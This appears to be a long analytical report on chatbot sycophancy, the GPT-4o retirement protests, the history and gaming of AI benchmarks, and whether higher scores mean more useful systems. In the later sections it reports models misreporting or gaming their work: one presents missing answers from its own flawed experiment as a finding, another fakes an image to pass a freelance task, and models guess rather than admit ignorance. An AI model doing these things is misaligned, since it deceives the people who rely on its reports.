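*Living with AI Companions* (2026) improves on a single survey by questioning the same chatbot users again later. It links sustained companionship with lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. But a failing marriage, for example, could by itself lead someone to see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. Kirk and colleagues' trial avoids this problem by assigning participants at random, but those participants hadn't sought out a companion. People who seek one out because they are lonely might benefit more from it or become more dependent on it.

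### The protests over GPT-4o

The argument over GPT-4o continued after OpenAI withdrew the April update. OpenAI removed the whole model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company brought the model back for paying subscribers within days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, this time with two weeks' notice.

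Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One person called GPT-4o "my safe haven", and another had used it as a partner in a creative business. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people write differently for an audience, so the percentages don't describe GPT-4o's users in general.

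The later protests were also about control. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of an emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) classified 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that users objected to the way OpenAI made such decisions, as well as to the loss of the model.

OpenAI (2026) justified retiring GPT-4o by pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand, because most users don't pay and so couldn't choose it. If one user in twelve was a subscriber, as in late 2026, about 1.2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day. Even 0.1% of 800 million weekly users would be 800,000 people.

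The person with the creative business lost something valuable in every sense. It is harder to judge whether the person who lost a safe haven did too. GPT-4o may have comforted someone who had nobody else to talk to, or it may have held their attention by agreeing with them while their problems got worse. We can't tell which from the strength of the protest, because people also miss things that were bad for them. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants became sadder about parting with the chatbot in the last week, even though it had done them no measurable good. But the average participant in a trial is a poor guide to how a model affects someone who has confided in it for a year.

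GPT-4o probably helped some of its most devoted users and harmed others, and we can't tell from the available studies which group was larger. The protests do show that users' approval can keep shaping a product after a company has recognized the danger. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave people more control over the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. This respects users' choices, but in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, most people who were given a choice picked the flattering chatbot.

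### Does flattery keep customers?

Developers can reply that flattery drives users away over time, so companies that want to keep their customers have a reason to remove it. OpenAI came close to this argument after the April update, when it called sycophantic conversations uncomfortable and unsettling and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training.

Even if the reply is correct, a company could easily miss the effect. Suppose 4% of subscribers to a frank chatbot cancel each month, and 5% of subscribers to a flattering one. At $20 a month, the average subscriber would pay $500 over 25 months for the frank chatbot and $400 over 20 months for the flattering one. But in a one-week test with 10,000 subscribers to each, about 100 would leave the frank chatbot and 125 the flattering one, a difference that could be due to chance. Meanwhile, thousands of thumbs-up ratings would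 favour the flattering chatbot.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether the reply is correct. In Kirk and colleagues' study, the appeal of warmth faded, which partly supports the reply, but people's desire for AI companionship grew at the same time. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks. They were no more likely to drop out than people with the other chatbots, but the researchers paid participants to finish, so this is weak evidence of how real customers would behave.

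*Living with AI Companions* recorded who was still using a chatbot at the follow-up. People who had used one more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, with an odds ratio of 1.95, where 1 would mean no association. The ratio for companionship was 1.03. This is some evidence against the idea that emotional attachment keeps people using chatbots, but heavy users may simply have found the chatbot more useful, and the comparison doesn't cover flattery.

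A developer could settle the matter by randomly assigning ordinary subscribers, with their consent, to a flattering or a frank version of its chatbot for a year. It would need to count cancellations and ask people whether they were glad they had used the chatbot, because customers can stay with a product that is bad for them. If subscribers with the flattering version left sooner, the pursuit of revenue would eventually push developers towards frankness. If they stayed longer but were less glad they had used it, the critics would be right about subscriptions as well as advertising.

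## How benchmark scores became the target

Almost all AI researchers watch benchmark scores, but few spend much time reading customers' ratings. A government agency did more than any company to make benchmark scores the field's measure of success, which complicates critics' claim that commercial pressure reaches research through these scores (premise 4).

### A funder that wanted proof

The idea of testing programs on shared data goes back at least to 1959, when Bill Highleyman set out many of its principles in a doctoral thesis on handwriting recognition, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). For decades, the idea had little influence on funding. DARPA, the American defence research agency and the field's main funder, gave large grants to a few leading researchers and asked for little in return. Its programme managers often couldn't judge the work themselves. *From Protoscience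 to Epistemic Monoculture* describes them looking for signs of nervousness in the researchers who presented it.

In the 1980s, AI failed to deliver what it had promised and lost much of its funding. Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition in 1985 that would let the agency measure its return on investment. Researchers would run their programs on recordings that were new to the programs. Whoever transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. This became known as the Common Task Framework, or informally as benchmarking.

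Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organized the first contest in 1987. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a statistical model that learned from data, which did slightly better. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* treats this result as a surprise that helped turn the field towards machine learning.

That first result was less clear than it sounds, because BBN's and Carnegie Mellon's systems took different tests. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, an official record of the tests, describes BBN's system transcribing 100 sentences from four speakers, with a method that adapts to each speaker's voice. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon reported results on a different 100 sentences, from ten speakers in a collection meant for systems that work with any voice. BBN's test was probably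 easier. The organizers first used the same sentences for both kinds of system in June 1988. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* says that the statistical approach won decisively that year, against more competitors.

Companies took part from the beginning. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits Fred Jelinek of IBM as well as Wayne, and says the method spread with DARPA's sponsorship and IBM's data. DARPA also chose problems with obvious commercial and military uses. But the demand for numbers came from the government, and it later grew stronger. A researcher quoted in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered DARPA funding "crazy" ideas that might lead to a breakthrough. The same researcher said DARPA's attitude was "show me the metrics" under Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001.

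DARPA wasn't seeking a commercial return, but it used benchmark scores because it was paying for work it couldn't otherwise evaluate. This makes it harder to blame investors for the field's reliance on scores. A ministry or charity that replaced them would also have trouble evaluating the work, and might well turn to scores too.

Scores also did a lot of good. According to *More than Marketing?* (2024), frequent testing let researchers build on small improvements, and clear goals made it easier for newcomers to join in. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians would have kept the test questions private, but researchers posted them online for anyone to use, and the field advanced anyway. Critics such as Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) accept these benefits in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven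 AI Cannot See*, but worry about ideas that score badly at first. Without scores, researchers would need another way to settle disputes, and the earlier ways included reputation and hype.

### What companies added

Companies gradually took over from the government as sponsors of competitions, and the leading machine learning conferences and journals came to expect record scores in the papers they accepted. Developers now announce the most important results at model launches instead, in press releases and blog posts whose readers include customers and journalists.

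*More than Marketing?* explains that benchmarks in computing began as hardware tests to help customers choose from a growing range of products. Press coverage made the scores matter more. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, write that one ranking of chatbots, Chatbot Arena, has "enormous sway" over the media. They also say that benchmarks influence funding decisions, but don't measure this effect. It is probably strongest for start-ups that have no sales to show investors.

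Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 leading American, European and Chinese developers mentioned when they announced new models in 2025. The developers mentioned at least one benchmark for 112 of the 139 models in the sample, and 231 benchmarks in total.

Developers do not all seem to be chasing the same few scores. Of the 231 benchmarks in the announcements that Baack and colleagues analysed, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (39%) appeared for only one model. Even the most popular benchmark, a set of competition problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 47% of the announcements. A customer who wants to compare two models may struggle to find a test with scores for both.

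Baack and colleagues conclude that developers choose benchmarks to tell a story of progress, and put their market position ahead of scientific comparison. Some of the variety in the benchmarks they choose has more innocent explanations, since a test of video generation is no use for a coding model, and developers need new tests when models have mastered the old ones. The way developers label benchmarks is better evidence of storytelling. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

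Developers also increasingly write the tests themselves. They fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Of the people who wrote benchmarks published in 2025, 49% worked in industry and 33% at universities. A company may know its customers' needs better than a professor does, but it can also choose tests on which its model does well.

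Revenue alone does not easily explain which subjects the benchmarks test. Baack and colleagues count ten mathematics tests among the 15 most popular benchmarks, and only three programming tests. (Their own breakdown shows that one of the ten, GPQA Diamond, consists of chemistry, physics and biology questions, so nine may be more accurate.) Few customers need help with competition problems, which developers probably favour because they are prestigious and easy to mark. During 2025, mathematics appeared in a falling share of announcements, while tests of planning and using software tools became more common. That shift is consistent with business customers influencing the choice of tests, but it could also simply reflect new abilities in the models.

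None of the 231 benchmarks tested for bias or safety. This shows what companies advertise rather than what they measure, because the study left out the separate technical documents where companies usually report safety results.

### How rewards move effort

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of how rewarding one part of a job can damage the rest. A worker divides their effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't, and putting more effort into one makes it harder to put effort into the other. If the employer offers a bigger bonus for the measured task, the worker shifts effort towards it. One of their examples was teachers, who might neglect pupils' curiosity if their pay depended on test results.

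Suppose an AI researcher has 40 hours a week to divide between raising a benchmark score and teaching the model to explain its mistakes clearly, which no benchmark measures. Each kind of work gets harder as it goes on, so assume that *h* hours produce √*h* units of improvement. If a unit of either brings the same reward, the best split is 20 hours on each. If a unit of score brings twice the reward, the best split is 32 hours on the score and 8 on explanations, a ratio of four to one, because the ratio of hours is the square of the ratio of rewards.

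| Reward for a unit of score, compared with a unit of clarity | Hours on score | Hours on clarity | Gain in score | Gain in clarity | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Twice as much | 32 | 8 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Three times as much | 36 | 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

When the reward for the score triples, the gain in score rises by about a third. But if users value both kinds of improvement equally, their total benefit falls by 11%. Someone who saw only the benchmark would think the change had succeeded.

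Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to weaken the reward for the measured task, or even to pay a fixed salary. The employer can also give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. An AI company could have a separate team work on explanations and not judge that team by benchmark scores.

Improving benchmark scores takes effort away from other work when total effort is fixed. But AI companies have grown so fast that the amount of work that no benchmark measures may have increased, even if its share has shrunk. There is also no loss if the two kinds of work help each other, for example if a model that gets better at mathematics also gets better at explaining its mistakes.

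In this example the score stays accurate because the model improves at what the benchmark tests. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes a different problem: a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. A high score on an AI benchmark can mislead in at least four ways, each with its own remedy.

| Failure | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
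| Leaked test questions | The model has seen the questions or answers in its training data | Use new or secret questions |
| Selective reporting | The developer tests many versions and publishes the best score | Publish every score |
| Training aimed at the test | The model practises tasks like those in the test and improves much less at anything else | Test it on unfamiliar tasks |
| A test of the wrong thing | The score is accurate, but the test doesn't measure what people care about | Write a different test, for example from real paid work |

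People have known about leaked questions since the first DARPA contests. According to Pallett, the organizers held some recordings back for later tests. But they reused 40 sentences from March 1987 in October, because BBN's system had made mistakes on them and the organizers wanted to show progress.

Tests can also contain wrong answers. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. According to Baack and colleagues, FutureHouse found that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. These subjects make up about 18% of the exam, so the errors would affect only around 5% of all its questions. That matters when two models are three points apart, though hardly at all when one scores 20% and the other 60%. More than 60% of the mentions of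 this exam in the 2025 announcements came after the review.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, seems hard to cheat because it has no fixed questions. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the same kind of formula developers use to train preference models. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

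Singh and colleagues analysed 2 million of these contests between 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had privately tested several unreleased versions of a model and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers found ten such versions from Google between January and March, and none from university laboratories.

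This helps a developer even if all the versions are equally good, because a score depends partly on who happens to vote. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a model made by the AI company Cohere. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

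Arena, the operator, replied that the gap between the identical copies was statistical noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. That was right, but a developer exploits this noise by publishing the best of many scores. With a margin that size, the highest score among 27 identical copies would on average be about 20 points too high.

Arena argued more convincingly that the advantage from luck shrinks as new visitors vote on the released model. It estimated that 50 private tests would add only about 11 points to a score after 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's expected share of votes from 50% to 51.6%. Singh and colleagues suggested a much larger effect, but their simulations are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. As Arena pointed out, the result depends on how much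 they assumed the versions would differ. The advantage from luck alone is therefore probably modest, although even a few points can decide which company announces that it has the top model.

Arena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, and that this benefits everyone. That is true only if they release the version that did well. Meta advertised the ranking of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed the two would match. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first public response ignored the main issue, that companies could quietly withdraw their other scores.

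A second complaint concerned data. Each contest gives developers examples of what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. Because visitors repeat requests, developers can see some of the questions in advance even though the test has no fixed set. In a sample that Cohere received, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

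Singh and colleagues tested how much the data helps by training three copies of a small model on different mixtures and comparing them with a competing model, Llama 3.1 8B. An AI judge chose the better answer to each of 500 requests taken from the site.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against the rival | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
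| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

"The Leaderboard Illusion" concludes that the gains from training on Arena data are specific to the leaderboard. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because it relies on a multiple-choice exam, which doesn't test conversation. The copies trained on more Arena data may have become better at answering ordinary requests from anyone, which would be a real improvement. Testing them on requests from another website would have distinguished between the two explanations. Arena objected that the experiment used no human votes.

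Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared there less often than its rivals. Arena was defending its own product. It promised to say explicitly that all developers may test several versions, and to mark the models it had retired. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would call the released model's score "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 new votes. That rule would have covered Meta's 27 versions. Singh and colleagues had asked for further changes, including publication of every score, which Arena's plan didn't include.

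Even if its rules were completely fair, the site would measure which answers visitors prefer at first sight. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings measured much the same thing, and in April 2025 they helped make one of its models sycophantic.

### Training tasks inspired by tests

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and now head of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, has described how launch announcements could influence training. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview, Patel asked him why models seemed smarter than their economic impact implied. Sutskever gave the example of a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

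One possible explanation, Sutskever said, is that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. Another is that developers can choose which tasks to use for reinforcement learning, and he thinks they inadvertently take inspiration from the evaluations ("evals") they will publish with the new model. He imagined them thinking, "I want the evals to look great."

Sutskever compared AI models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career.

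Patel remarked that "the real reward hacking is the human researchers" who concentrate too much on evaluations. Reward hacking usually means that a model finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task properly. In Patel's version, researchers take the shortcut, and their reward is a good launch.

Sutskever's account is the clearest link between commerce and scores, because he describes a wish to impress people on launch day. But he said only that it "could explain" the gap, based it partly on what he had heard about other companies, and gave no measurements. He also runs a company betting on a different approach to research. Models have improved greatly since then, so his example of the two errors may be out of date.

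Practising for a test can be useful. If the test consists of real software faults, a model that practises repairing similar faults is learning something customers want. The harm depends on how different the test is from the work, and on how well the model applies what it has learned to new problems. Sutskever thinks models are much worse at this than people.

### Marks for guessing

Benchmark scoring can also reward bad behaviour. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models hallucinate, or confidently state things that aren't true.

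Suppose a model is 30% confident of an answer. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and answering "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing would be the better strategy even at 1% confidence. If the benchmark instead deducts a point for each wrong answer, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and "I don't know" is the better response.

With a penalty of one point, guessing pays only when the model is more than 50% confident. To set the threshold at some other level *t*, the penalty has to be *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), which is nine points for a threshold of 90%. (Kalai and colleagues give two points for 75%, but their formula gives three.)

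The way a benchmark marks wrong answers can have a large effect on a leaderboard. Suppose two models each answer the same 60 questions out of 100 correctly. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets four right. Under the usual marking, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, the second model wins by 64 to 60. If the benchmark deducts a point for each wrong answer, the second model's 36 errors reduce its score to 28, and the first model wins by 60 to 28.

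Kalai and colleagues checked ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, an AI model grades answers on a ten-point scale, but saying "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented facts. They don't think another specialized test for hallucination would help much, since a developer whose model admits uncertainty would still lose points on all the others. They want the existing benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state in the question how confident a model should be before answering.

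The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the answer will be used. A wrong guess at a drug dose could kill someone, while getting a film title wrong wastes a few seconds of the user's time. Code that might be wrong may still be useful, because a programmer can test it by running it. Kalai and colleagues accept that no benchmark can match its penalties to all these situations, so they suggest announcing a threshold, even a fairly arbitrary one.

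Marking can't be the only cause of hallucination, because the same paper shows that models would make things up after pre-training, before anyone had trained them to do well on a test. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Benchmarks could explain why later training doesn't remove these errors. But the evidence for this is a mathematical argument about what a model should do to maximize its score, not a comparison of models trained under different marking rules.

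Leading models still guessed often in late 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its AA-Omniscience test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted ignorance. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the firm reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. At that rate, a model that got 60 out of 100 questions right would give about 24 wrong answers and admit ignorance on about 16 questions.

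*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The Claude and GPT models ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, so the conditions weren't identical.

These rates are consistent with Kalai and colleagues' theory but don't prove it. All the developers faced benchmarks that mark answers only as right or wrong, so the marking alone can't explain why one model guesses about 15 times as often as another. The companies may have used different training data or made different decisions about how willing a model should be to answer. Some customers may also prefer a doubtful answer to none, so a company could encourage guessing even if every benchmark penalized it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI. Fourteen months after the paper, OpenAI's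 model had the highest of these four rates. OpenAI either found guessing hard to remove or had other priorities.

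## Whether higher scores bring more useful systems

A score can rise because a model has become more capable, but developers can also raise it without improving the model much, for example by publishing only the best of many attempts. If scores track general ability, models with higher scores should also be better at work that no test covers, whereas they should be no better at it if developers are mostly gaming the tests.

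Most of the evidence falls between these predictions, so a better question is how much more useful a system becomes when its score rises. Measuring this is slow and expensive because people have to judge the models on tasks that developers didn't prepare for.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change solves the problem. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. Of the 296, 265 had passed the tests.

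The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after an adjustment for their strictness. METR measured that strictness by giving them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. After this adjustment, models scored an average of 24 percentage points below their benchmark results. With that gap, a model that passed the tests on 60% of problems would have an adjusted score of 36%, which means maintainers would accept about 24% of its changes.

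Some rejected changes were just untidy, but others didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The models had only one attempt, without the feedback that human programmers usually get. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Benchmark scores rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers. When METR counted only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4 points, with a very large margin of error. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Trying to raise scores can't explain that improvement, but complaints from paying programmers might.

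Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject other solutions that work. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem.

High benchmark scores did not lead to useful help in a 2025 trial by METR. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of 246 tasks, and the 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The result surprised METR and other experts because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

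That trial is out of date because it tested tools from early 2025. METR ran a second one with newer tools. *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (2026) estimates that developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but they probably understate the time saved, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Their reluctance suggests that they found the tools useful, but developers in the first trial also thought, mistakenly, that AI had made them faster.

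### Epoch AI's own work

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a first test in February, when Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI three tasks from his job. One was to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model. The page looked impressive, but many of its predictions were far from the original's. AI also failed to write a publishable article or to copy a finished one into the group's newsletter.

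In October the group expanded the idea by giving six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders marked the results by hand against a list of what Epoch AI expects from an employee. A score of 100% would mean the group could hand the task over to AI.

Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

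Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% in October. Each company's next model scored higher on the index. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's gain carried over to Epoch AI's work, but OpenAI's didn't.

Eleven tasks is a small sample, and a research group's work isn't typical of work across the economy. But one odd task couldn't produce a 17-point gap by itself, since even a 100-point difference on one of 11 tasks would move the average by only about 9 points.

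Every model failed every task, but this understates what AI can do, because the test leaves out some work that AI already does well. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and the group now partly automates that work. Hong also found that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee.

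Many of the failures came from poor judgment. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. In November, models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

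OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a model to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. The ARC-AGI-3 score is hard to explain by memorization alone, but it didn't predict how the model would handle a faulty experiment.

Models did much worse when they had to make a discovery. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could match a published training technique they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Few workers could have invented the technique either, so this result is a better guide to AI research than to ordinary jobs.

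### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on very different ones, as we would expect if scores reflect general ability. Lee gives separate scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall, with 167 in software engineering.

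These differences are small compared with the pace of progress. Fable 5.2 later scored 174 overall, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 8 points above GPT-6 Astra, whose scores in the two subjects were only 6 points apart. Very small gaps mean little, since Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166 instead of 164.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because gaming the tests could also produce it. A rich developer can prepare for every famous test, and each new generation of models usually gets more of that preparation as well as more computing power. Most benchmarks also have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check, so a model could do well on all of them and still struggle with a vague request from a manager. Hong and colleagues found that models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis,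 than at open-ended ones.

Personal experience with unusual tasks helps somewhat, since developers can't have practised them. The business professor Ethan Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its release, judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but well behind in some important areas (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He added that the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. This is one enthusiast's opinion, but it fits Epoch AI's results fairly well. Models have generally improved, but their scores still hide large gaps.

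### Tests built from paid work

Some benchmark designers try to close the gap by using tasks from real jobs. OpenAI's GDPval covers a wide range of tasks in the American economy, and hundreds of experts helped create it. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, but Epoch AI noted that AI's economic effects remained muted. It attributed this to the fact that benchmarks tend to use self-contained tasks, while real work is messier.

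The Remote Labor Index gives a much lower estimate of what AI can do. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as a success only if the AI's version is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 projects (15.8%). When the index came out less than a year earlier, the best model succeeded on six (2.5%).

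This is good evidence that newer models are more useful, but the models account for only part of the improvement. The testers also gave the newer ones better tools, bigger budgets and a second AI that criticized drafts until it approved them. They didn't report how the older models would have done with the same help.

The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human ones. It adjusted the AI judge to accept about 3% of older models' projects, as the human judges had. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted only 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so an automatic score can be fairly useful for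 comparing models even when it is a poor measure of how good they are.

*GDPx* is a newer benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It covers finance, law, chip design and other fields that Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose because they expect AI to earn the most there.

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Jobs across the American economy | Level with experts by February 2026 |
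| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 15.8% of projects at a professional standard |
| GDPx | Fields with the most expected AI revenue | 12% in early November 2026 |

Models rank differently on different kinds of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led GDPx later in November despite being weak at software engineering. Epoch AI scored the same model 17 points below Fable 5.2.

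### Market value and social value

Benchmarks of paid work are closer to customers' needs than competition mathematics is, but they measure market value. One project in the Remote Labor Index is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. If the advertisement works, some of the new customers will come from rival companies, whose losses don't affect the score. The index also leaves out the lost income of the animator the AI replaces.

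The index also gives no extra weight to work whose benefit to people far exceeds its fee, such as a translated leaflet for a clinic's patients, and it can't include work that nobody could afford to commission.

GDPx follows the market even more closely. Kan and colleagues criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is so uneven. They deliberately left government out of GDPx. That omission makes sense for predicting revenue, but government offices help many people who couldn't pay for the service, and a developer that set its priorities by GDPx would have no reason to improve that help. GDPx can still reflect social value, since it also covers biology and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

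### Productivity and profit

Field studies can show whether AI helps people at work, though the best-known ones tested old systems. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, with the least experienced agents gaining most. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomized experiments covering 4,867 programmers. Those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, although the estimate is imprecise.

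These assistants would score very poorly on today's benchmarks, so a system doesn't need a high score to be useful. Neither study shows how much more useful a higher-scoring model would be. To measure that, an employer would have to give some workers an older model and others a newer one, and compare their output.

Companies' own reports look less encouraging. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. This may mean that better scores aren't producing better tools. But the figure counts any effect, whatever its size, so the benefits could have grown at companies that already had them.

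Profit also measures private return. If AI saves every insurer $2 per claim and competition forces them to cut their prices by the same amount, their profits don't change and their customers get the whole benefit.

Even a large improvement in a model may bring a company no benefit at first, because someone has to check the work. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, checking the AI's attempt takes two, and the person has to do the whole task if the attempt fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, using AI takes 11.75 hours on average. A sixfold improvement, to 15.8%, reduces that to about 10.4 hours, which is still longer than doing the task by hand. AI saves time only above 20%, but a further rise to 90% would cut the total to three hours.

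McKinsey's figure could be flat because adoption is slow, even if the models are excellent. Companies need time to reorganize work, train staff and connect AI to their records. Price matters too, and Kan and colleagues say Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. The figure doesn't show whether slow adoption, price or the models themselves are responsible.

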